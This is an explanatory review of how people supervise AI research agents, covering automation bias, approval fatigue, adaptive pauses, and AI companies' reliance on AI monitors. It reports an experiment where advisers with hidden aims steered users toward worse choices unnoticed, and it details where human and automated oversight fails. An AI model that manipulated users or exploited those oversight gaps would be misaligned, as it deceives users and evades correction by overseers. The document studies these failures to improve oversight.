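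A smaller concern is that Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the data, and registering late weakens that safeguard. This could matter for a borderline result, but an effect of 72 points would be hard to produce just by choosing a favourable test.

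### Advisers with hidden aims

The agent in the farming trial was honest, but an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, tested advisers that weren't on the user's side. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser.

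One adviser was neutral. Another had hidden instructions to promote one of the worse options. It would score 100 points if the user ended up preferring that option and none if the user preferred the best one. A third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

The two advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people preferred it at first, multiplying the odds by five would raise that to about 56%. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics didn't reliably increase the effect.

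Following the adviser was an error here, so this is evidence of overreliance rather than deference. This overreliance was hard to detect from participants' satisfaction. For financial decisions, 87% called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. For emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 87.2%. Some participants said, without prompting, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. The size of the effect may not carry over to research, because the choices were hypothetical, the advisers had each user's personality profile, and people doing research often have data to check advice against.

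## Why is it hard to supervise an agent that mostly works alone?

Supervising an agent that gets most things right means waiting for the rare mistake. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this is a very difficult job to do well. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic systems did the routine work and human operators took over when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators therefore faced the hardest situations with less practice than before and less idea of what the plant was doing.

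People who supervise AI agents can have the same problems. Their attention drifts, approving becomes a habit, they lose track of the work, and their own skills may fade.

### Attention falls when little goes wrong

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Asking operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to an agent's log, which has more to read than a dial, but agents can run for many hours.

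*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's errors. Each of 36 participants used an agent for six short Python tasks. The researchers arranged for the agent's code to be correct in two tasks, to fail an automatic check in two, and to contain a silent error that passed the check in two.

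Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the error and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

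A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this result is tentative. The experiment also can't show what happens when errors are rare, because two-thirds of the tasks contained one. If people miss this many errors when errors are common, they may well miss a larger share when an agent is usually right.

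Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. Because code was hard to review, developers had started to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

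Bainbridge pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people, nobody can check those decisions as it makes them. The operator monitoring it can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A researcher whose agent fits forty statistical models in ten minutes is in the same position, and will miss any error that leaves the results looking acceptable.

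### Approval requests become routine

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people see so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

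A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A careful user refuses those 30, while a careless user refuses 30 at random and so stops only about one bad request on average. Both approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, we need to know which requests were bad.

The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything automatically, and users may well read plans more carefully than single commands. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for a small change. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since it could mean that users paid less attention or that the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

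Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, which gave it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. And if people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the decline would be due to which testers got that far rather than to fatigue. Still, the experiment measures how many bad requests people miss, which an approval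 rate doesn't. It also fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed agents' code often approved some actions without close review.

Reviewing finished code may become routine too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, when they also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

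Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign of habit. They argue that reviewers whose trust in the agents was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code had improved. The study did not measure code quality directly, and developers updated the agents during the year.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, and found that approval rose with experience and barely changed with the date. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a related analysis, reports the same result. This makes a general improvement in agents a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because everyone's later reviews also come at later dates. Reviewers may also have taught their agents to write better code for their particular project. The change is modest, with 52%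 of reviewers becoming more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews and 28% becoming less so.

### Coming back to a finished run

Operators in the plants Bainbridge described sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Otherwise, they had to make decisions with minimal information. A researcher who returns to a finished run can't watch it in progress, so they have to work out what happened from the records.

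In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents for research almost every day. Their fields included AI, neuroscience and economics. Most of their runs lasted hours, and making sense of the results typically took half an hour to two hours, sometimes longer.

| Field | Typical length of a run | Time spent making sense of it |
|---|---|---|
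| Machine learning and neuroscience | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes–1 hour |
| Retina neuroscience | 1–4 hours | 30 minutes–1 hour |
| AI for science | 1–8 hours | 1–2 hours |
| Computational neuroscience | 5 to over 19 hours | Over 2 hours |

The participants' own estimates suggest that a long run doesn't need proportionally more review than a short one, but that a short run can take longer to understand than to carry out.

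All 12 participants struggled to work out what the agent had decided and why. A written plan helped only partly, because it left open which hypotheses to pursue first and what to do when something was unclear. One participant saw an agent drop promising hypotheses for no visible reason. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found a programming error that had changed the result. A third discovered by accident that the agent had fixed the sample size at 20 instead of 2,000.

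Participants also struggled to connect the agent's outputs to their research goal. A log lists events in the order they happened, but a researcher usually wants to know which results support a hypothesis and which contradict it. One neuroscientist built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows and phases of the task as columns, to see where each hypothesis held up. They also kept a file of research aims and told the agent to consult it at every review.

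Every participant reported delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were useful, and less when they couldn't. One became reluctant to start long runs after hidden decisions caused serious trouble. But people who can see an agent's decisions may still not judge them independently. When an agent set out its options and reasons clearly, another participant followed its top recommendation about 80% of the time.

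Complete records don't solve the problem either, because there is too much to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a system of five agents asked to find the two US presidents' birth cities that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain what it did is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

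### Right answers from the wrong method

Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary laboratory work. The scientists set a task, ran the agent and examined its outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching it continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

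Using one fly's speed in place of the average works only when that fly happens to be typical. If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, the average is 10, and the agent gets the right answer by using the middle fly. If that fly had moved at 14, the agent would have answered 14, but the true average would be about 11.3.

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). The analysis combines several files, and some programming languages count video frames from zero while others count from one. An agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs, and the graph still looks right. The lead researcher could quickly check the data by plotting the left and right front legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This catches some serious mistakes, but the legs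 can still appear to alternate when every label is off by one frame.

More detailed instructions could prevent some of these errors, but the team disagreed about how much detail to give. If scientists specify every step, they do much of the agent's thinking, and a test no longer measures what the agent can do. The agent has to work out the method itself when they specify little. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

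Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have enough control to change it. In the systems they studied, developers had put more effort into ways of intervening, such as approval requests, than into helping people understand the agent's work. A pause button doesn't help much if people can't tell when to press it. The fieldwork shows in detail how errors can go unnoticed in research, but it covers too few cases, all from one laboratory, to estimate how often this happens.

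### Skills fade without use

Bainbridge pointed out that operators who stop running a plant by hand get worse at it. An experienced operator can bring the plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Their knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than normal.

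The first people to supervise automated plants had already learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that later generations would never learn those skills. Junior scientists could face the same problem with agents. The biologist in Ai2's interviews who limited AI use while learning seems to have been trying to avoid this.

Some evidence suggests that these skills matter when people supervise agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if the pattern is real, practice at using agents doesn't replace knowing how to do the work.

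Evidence that agents cause people to lose these skills is much weaker. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote all their code, but nobody tested this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites several studies that link AI use to weaker skills or less critical thinking. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between areas of the brain. They may have been thinking less at the time, but this doesn't show that they became worse at writing or at checking an agent's work.

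### Do agents make people worse at supervising them?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame the design of current agents as well as human psychology. Agents produce more information than people can follow and interrupt users' work with repeated requests for permission. People get tired and start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They also get less practice at the thinking that supervision requires.

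The agents could then get worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, so if tired users approve whatever sounds convincing, training could teach agents to be convincing instead of correct. Later users would find it even harder to notice mistakes.

This position paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test the whole argument. The feedback loop is a possibility that nobody has yet measured. Passi also co-wrote both the developer interviews and the laboratory fieldwork, so the three works aren't independent.

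Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that authorising an agent's actions, which are often part of a long plan, is different from judging search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

A better objection is Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than newer users. If using agents made people passive, we might expect experienced users to interrupt less. They may instead have become more efficient supervisors.

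However, the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 turns contain a serious but well-hidden error. A new user interrupts 50 turns and catches 10 of these errors. An experienced user interrupts 90 turns. The data would fit the experienced user catching 30 errors, but would also fit them catching only five and making the other 85 interruptions because the agent was slow or stuck.

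Logs can also miss careful supervision, because some of it may look like inactivity. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed a silent error, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it.

Both sides could be partly right. With experience, people might get better at noticing when an agent is stuck but become less likely to question a plausible result. The existing studies don't settle this. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which a break might fix, whereas Mitchell and colleagues also worry about skills that fade over months or years.

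A better test would follow the same people for several months from when they first use an agent. Researchers would plant a known number of errors in the agent's work, some obvious and some silent, and record how many errors each participant caught and how often they stopped the agent unnecessarily. They would randomly assign some participants to keep doing part of the work by hand, and test everyone's skills without an agent at the beginning and end.

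If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people would catch fewer silent errors over time, and those who never worked by hand would lose the most skill. If experienced users are simply more efficient, they would approve more actions but catch as many errors as before.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how often people disagree with an agent and how long they spend on reviews. These measures are easier to collect but have the same weakness as approval rates, because people should disagree less with an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Planted errors avoid this problem, but Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Researchers would therefore have to plant only a few errors per person and recruit many people.

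## How can oversight be designed so that people step in where it counts?

Researchers can't watch everything an agent does, so designers have tried to involve them where their decisions matter most. Some tools let people revise the plan or change a run in progress. In others, the software determines when to request human input. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to approve and review agents' work, which leaves open what people should still check themselves.

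### Shared plans

At an ordinary checkpoint, a researcher approves a plan once and the agent then carries it out. The document editor in *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes planning with execution. The researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, edits it, and assigns each step to themselves or to the agent. They can run the whole plan at once, or run one step at a time and correct each result before the next step uses it. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the agent replaces them.

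Suppose the agent's first step finds 13 papers. The researcher deletes two that are off topic, adds one a colleague recommended, and only then lets the agent summarise the list. In a chat window, they would have to describe these changes in a new message and hope the agent applied them correctly.

The design was based on interviews with nine doctoral students, who each brought notes from a real project. All nine wanted AI to help them find and understand literature, but they preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. One said that with reading and tinkering, "the process is as helpful as the final result."

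In a lab study, 16 doctoral students and postdocs in computer science and related fields tried both Cocoa and a chat interface that ran on the same agent. They worked with each for about 25 minutes on open questions from their own projects.

| Measure | Chat window | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median rating out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use (median rating out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Useful (median rating out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
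| Time spent reading the agent's output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Time spent improving the output or doing steps themselves | 3.1% | 15.2% |

The differences in steering and in how people spent their time were statistically significant, but the difference in ease of use was not. People made more corrections when corrections took less effort. However, they didn't find the results more useful, and nobody else assessed them, so the study shows that Cocoa gave people more control but not that it improved their research. The study also can't show which feature helped, because the chat window lacked all of them.

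Most of the 16 participants who tried Cocoa gave every step to the agent, including steps that Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious about what the agent would do, and one said there wasn't time to do steps by hand. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, experiments, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the final step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Another would have given the agent more steps if the project had been at an earlier stage.

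Short laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how much researchers delegate. But the seven participants had volunteered for a second study, so they may have liked the tool more than most people would. Cocoa's agent also couldn't run code, so the findings apply mainly to work with literature.

Another weakness of a shared plan is that researchers can keep a decision for themselves only if the plan lists it. In the drug-trial example, a step labelled "clean the data" would hide the choice of how to handle data from patients who dropped out. Making that choice a separate human step would create a checkpoint, but somebody would first have to notice the choice.

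### Changing a run while it is under way

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a system for people who want to step in after work has begun. One agent writes a to-do list in an ordinary file, and another carries out the first unfinished item. The first agent then reviews the result and updates the list. A web page shows each action and file change as it happens.

The user can pause the run at any moment, which halts all calls to the underlying models. They can then rewrite the to-do list, fix a line of code or run a command of their own, and let the agents continue from there. The software notifies the agent about changed files, which is important because the designers in Son and colleagues' study stopped intervening after an agent undid their edits. Users can also return to an earlier version of a file if a correction turns out badly.

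Yang and Weng evaluated the system without human intervention, the feature that makes it distinctive. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require an AI system to search, read files and reason over several steps. The system answered 74% of the test questions correctly, ahead of the two open-source systems in the comparison. This shows that adding controls for people needn't make an agent worse at working alone, but the evaluation didn't test whether people would use those controls at the right time.

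Live control also depends on somebody watching. An average task in the evaluation took about 20 minutes, and a person could plausibly watch all of it. Few people could watch a run that lasts all night, so the pause button would be useful only if something alerted them to check.

### Pauses that adapt to the user

The research pipeline in *AutoResearchClaw* has a feature called SmartPause that is meant to involve the researcher where it counts. At each stage, the system estimates its own uncertainty and pauses for the researcher when the estimate passes a threshold. It learns this threshold from the researcher's past responses, so it pauses less often at stages where they nearly always approve.

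The weak point is that the system learns from approvals without knowing whether anybody read the proposal. Let e be the share of proposals that are bad, and d the chance that the researcher notices a bad one. If the researcher overrules only the bad proposals they notice, then:

override rate = e × d

Two stages can have the same override rate for opposite reasons, as in this invented example.

| | Literature screening | Experiment design |
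|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals (e) | 3% | 30% |
| Chance that the researcher notices a bad one (d) | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate (e × d) | 3% | 3% |
| Bad proposals that get through with a pause | 0 in 100 | 27 in 100 |
| Bad proposals that get through without a pause | 3 in 100 | 30 in 100 |

The researcher reads everything at the first stage, where there is little to correct, and approves almost everything at the second without looking. The approval records are identical, so a system that learns from them would become equally likely to skip the pause for approval at either stage.

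This is reasonable in one sense, because dropping either pause lets through only three more bad proposals in every hundred. But a researcher who started reading carefully at the experiment design pause would catch 27 more bad designs in every hundred. SmartPause responds to how useful a pause has been with this researcher, and has no way to estimate how useful it would be if they paid attention. Once it drops the pause, it also gets little evidence that it should start pausing there again.

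The uncertainty estimate provides some protection, but a system can be confident and wrong. In the cross-validation example, the unattended pipeline carried on with meaningless results.

One remedy is to measure d, the share of flawed proposals the researcher catches, by planting some. If the researcher catches only two of 20, d is roughly 10%, so if they override 3% of the real proposals, about 30% of those are probably bad. The system should then keep the pause and make the proposal easier to check, for example by showing a small trial result beside it. A simpler remedy is to keep a few random pauses at every stage, however often the researcher has approved before. This preserves the chance to object but doesn't show whether anybody is reading the proposals.

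The developers compared seven settings for human involvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SmartPause. There is no evidence yet on whether SmartPause works better than fixed checkpoints.

### Pausing when research paths fork

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, base pauses on the state of the research instead of the user's habits. Their system works in cycles of literature search and data analysis, mostly in biology. They designed it for cycles that take minutes, in contrast to systems that work for up to 12 hours before a researcher can respond. In its semi-autonomous mode, an agent decides after each cycle whether to continue. It should stop and ask when, for instance:

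- the results contradict each other on a point that affects the main hypothesis
- the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions
- the same evidence supports competing conclusions
- the user's question could mean several things
- the next step is a complex analysis that the user didn't request.

The user can approve the next cycle, remove tasks, add data or change the objective. By default, this mode runs for at most five cycles, while the fully autonomous mode can run for 20 without any checkpoint.

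Several items on this list are judgement calls, so the system pauses where human input is useful. The rules also don't make it ask less often when a user approves without reading. But an agent can pause for a choice only if it recognises that there is one. When Gao and Xiao's agents chose between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares, nothing forced them to treat this as a decision worth raising with a person.

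Running the same analysis several times and pausing where the runs differ would expose some hidden choices. It would miss others because runs of one model may tend towards the same choices, as they did in the judgement-call trial when the agent was not told to take sides. Using several different models should reveal more, at a higher cost.

Weidener and colleagues tested only the data analysis agent, which correctly answered 48.8% of the open-ended questions on a computational biology benchmark. An agent that is wrong this often could create false contradictions or hide real ones. Nobody has measured whether the system pauses at the right times.

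### Asking for the researcher's view first

A pause gives the researcher a chance to make a judgement call, but they may still adopt whatever the agent recommends. One design meant to prevent this has the agent ask for the researcher's view before giving its own. Another has the agent present the best case for each option without recommending one.

Neither has strong evidence behind it. The judgement-call paper proposes asking for the user's view first, but its trial didn't test either approach, and no published experiment with research agents seems to have done so.

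The trial's results give a rough idea of how much the first design might help. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% when it agreed. If everyone stated a view first and then behaved like these participants, the agent's randomly assigned preference would match their view half the time. They would then end up with the agent's option in about (93% + 60%) / 2 = 76.5% of decisions, compared with 86% in the trial. The effect of the agent's preference would fall from 72 percentage points to 53, which is still large.

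Even this could be optimistic, because people who took a side without being asked probably had firmer opinions than people who have to give one when asked. Asking for a reason as well as an opinion might make people think harder, or it might just slow them down.

Presenting both cases with no recommendation at all could reduce the agent's influence further, because the researcher wouldn't know which option it preferred. Setting out the alternatives clearly may not be enough, since one researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues still usually followed the agent's top recommendation. An agent could also favour one side through the order of the options or the quality of the arguments, and it still chooses which options to mention.

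Both designs take time, and a researcher who has to write an opinion on 50 small choices will soon answer carelessly. It may be better to have the agent run the analysis with each option and ask the researcher only when the choice changes the conclusion. In the farming example, the choice between two measures of yield deserves a person's time because it could decide whether the service met the board's threshold. A choice that moves the estimate from 6% to 5.9% probably doesn't.

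### Why agents now approve other agents' actions

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now both use an automated check to decide whether an agent may take an action. One reason is that people make these decisions badly, as Anthropic found when most of its testers approved a dangerous command.

Another reason is that people are slow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in November 2026, cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. The report explains the resulting pressure with Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

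speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project needs ten hours of analysis and ten hours of human review. An agent that does the analysis ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, making the project only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Review now takes ten of the 11 hours, so it is the obvious thing to automate next.

Automated checks block only the kinds of action that somebody has defined as risky, and companies themselves warn that a check "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". A check that uses a model similar to the agent's may share the agent's blind spots.

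A more basic limit for researchers is that a check on dangerous actions does not cover judgement calls about the analysis. It may stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a dataset, but it is not meant to stop the agent from excluding 20 patients. Automated approval can therefore help researchers if they use the time they save to think about the analysis, but it could do harm if they assume that the check has covered that too.

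### How much review have AI companies handed over?

*Handoff* describes how AI companies are delegating their own research and development to agents, and it distinguishes three things they can hand over. These companies' experience may show other researchers where such delegation leads.

| What companies hand over | How far this has gone |
|---|---|
| Execution | Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase |
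| Review | OpenAI's reporting implies that its monitors refer 0.001–0.01% of internal coding runs to people |
| Decisions | People still set the main directions and approve consequential steps, but the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026 |

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, people review roughly one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer.

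These figures cover only dedicated safety review, so they leave out engineers who read or redirect the agents they are working with. The claim in the report's summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity therefore makes human involvement sound rarer than it probably is. But the figures show that the companies rely on AI monitors to select what safety reviewers see.

A sudden problem could overwhelm those reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 new flags would take them 100 weeks, though a company would presumably find more people in an emergency. Stopping a problem can also take much longer than noticing it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

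Apollo wants the US government to set a standard for what companies disclose. Its proposals include:

- the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers
- the time it takes to flag, review and fix a problem
- how independently agents work on each type of task, and any line of research in which they lead every task
- the computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval
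- the decisions reserved for people, and any case where an agent made one anyway
- how often people overrule deliberately flawed proposals on those reserved decisions.

The first and last proposals are the most useful for judging human oversight because they measure what people catch instead of how often they approve. For example, if a monitor flags 90 of 100 planted flaws but reviewers recognise only 80% of the flagged flaws as real problems, the company catches 72 and misses 28.

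Other fields already test human reviewers with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the assessor already knows. Apollo has planted failures in agents' work to test the automated checks in Claude Code and Codex, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what those checks flag. Tests of people probably overstate how well they normally perform, since people look harder when they suspect a test. Apollo also carries out tests of this kind, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much testing companies need.

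A university laboratory could try the idea on a small scale. A supervisor might tell a student in advance that one in every 20 analysis plans the student reviews will contain a planted flaw, then discuss any that the student misses.

### Can people delegate interpretation?

*Agentic research is oxymoronic* (Hogg, 2026) argues that when agents interpret results, the activity stops being research, however well people oversee them. Hogg, a postdoctoral astronomer, used agents almost daily for eight months and found that they usually speed up "grunt work" such as debugging. On this view, people can delegate a calculation because they can verify the answer, but an interpretation has no correct answer to check it against.

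Hogg argues that keeping a person in the loop doesn't solve this. Researchers should interpret the result themselves if they are able to, because otherwise they can't honestly take responsibility for the agent's interpretation.

The second half of this argument is convincing, but the first is weaker. Professors often let students draft an interpretation that the professors could have written, and then argue with it. Hogg also says that questioning an interpretation is a form of interpretation. If so, a researcher who seriously challenges an agent's draft has done some of the interpreting.

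The argument then depends on whether people challenge the draft, and the evidence on this point is more favourable to Hogg. In the judgement-call trial, participants often neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Hogg's boundary is also hard to apply. Averaging a column of numbers is easy to verify, but choosing which column to average may be a judgement call. A scientist who means to delegate only the grunt work could hand over part of the interpretation without noticing.

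Hogg wants journals to require a statement that the authors did all the interpretation themselves. This might discourage people from delegating everything, but it would be hard to enforce, and some authors would sign it sincerely and be wrong. Many of the trial's participants felt the recommendation was mostly their own, although coin flips had shaped the choices behind it. Hogg's proposal that authors publish all their data and results seems more useful, because it would let other scientists see whether a different choice leads to a different conclusion.

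### Who answers for an agent's work?

Pennock and two co-authors argue that scientists must oversee their agents and answer for the results. In their view, scientists should be closely involved from the beginning and at crucial decisions, and should treat an agent somewhat like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. If an agent has done nearly everything, a person could still audit the analysis or repeat an experiment, but the three consider this less than ideal.

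They also think it is reckless to use AI to conduct research without reviewing the output. This could have legal consequences, because US federal rules allow institutions to find someone guilty of research misconduct for recklessness, even without intent to deceive.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, disagrees with part of this argument. Levy accepts that AI systems can't answer for a paper, but points out that science doesn't require this of every author. As one option, Levy proposes that authors be responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. Many large projects already work this way, since a statistician may be unable to defend the laboratory measurements. Under that rule, though, nobody would be responsible for statistics done by an agent. Making the scientist who used the agent answer for its work would solve this, however journals define authorship.

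The journal norms in *AI and authorship* go further and hold human authors solely accountable for everything they submit. Authors must verify the citations, data, code, statistical claims, interpretations and conclusions that AI helped to produce.

### When there is too much to review

An obvious objection is that nobody can check this much. Lotz and Wenzel report that the records of complex agent systems are already too long for people to review, and that the review of papers and grant proposals is also reaching its limits. *Handoff* gives an extreme example in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

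Nobody needed to read all of the work, because a machine verified the result. Most research has no equivalent check, so the same volume of work in medicine or economics would be a much bigger problem.

Pennock and co-authors respond that people shouldn't sacrifice accountability and rigour for efficiency, though they allow that routine work such as molecular screening might one day need less supervision. If people can't review the work, they should presumably delegate less of it. A single laboratory could follow this advice, but companies competing to develop AI have a strong incentive to ignore it. They lose time when their agents are delayed, while some of the harm from a missed error may fall on other people.

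A scientist could reasonably be accountable for a paper without reading everything, provided they made the main judgement calls, limited what the agent could change, and tested the result in ways that would expose a serious error. They might be better able to defend the paper than someone who skimmed the entire log. However, the designs that would help most with judgement calls have been tested the least.

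### Which design suits which failure?

The table matches failures from earlier sections to designs that might prevent them. Some of these designs limit the damage instead of calling for a person's attention. Many developers want this when they ask for agents that are bounded, observable and reversible.

| Failure | Design | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the goal or ignores an instruction | A shared plan that both can edit | In the laboratory study by Feng and colleagues, 16 researchers found the agent easier to steer, but nobody tested whether their research improved |
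| People see a problem but avoid correcting it because the agent undoes their edits | Live control, with an agent that takes account of edits | Twelve designers used such an agent in a small study; Yang and Weng didn't test their version with users |
| An infeasible experiment or an overstated conclusion ruins the paper | Fixed checkpoints at the most consequential stages | *AutoResearchClaw* produced more acceptable papers with them, but on only ten topics and with scripted human input |
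| People approve dangerous actions without reading | Automated approval | The check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, in Anthropic's own test |
| Adaptive pauses disappear because nobody reads the proposals | Planted flaws and occasional random pauses | Airports and clinical laboratories use similar tests, but nobody has published one for people who supervise research agents |
| The agent makes a judgement call without mentioning it | Pauses where research paths fork | Weidener and colleagues built this but didn't test when it pauses |
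| People adopt the agent's preference | Asking for their view first, or presenting the best case for each option | No test with research agents; the trial's figures suggest that asking first would help only modestly |
| The agent does something irreversible | Restricted permissions, and work on a copy of the data | Developers say they want this, and the logic is strong, but these studies didn't measure how much harm it prevents |
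| A plausible result hides an error in the method | Checks designed to expose specific errors, such as a graph or a video | A few cases in which such a check revealed an error, or would have |
| Supervisors lose the skills they need | Regular work without an agent | No long-term test |
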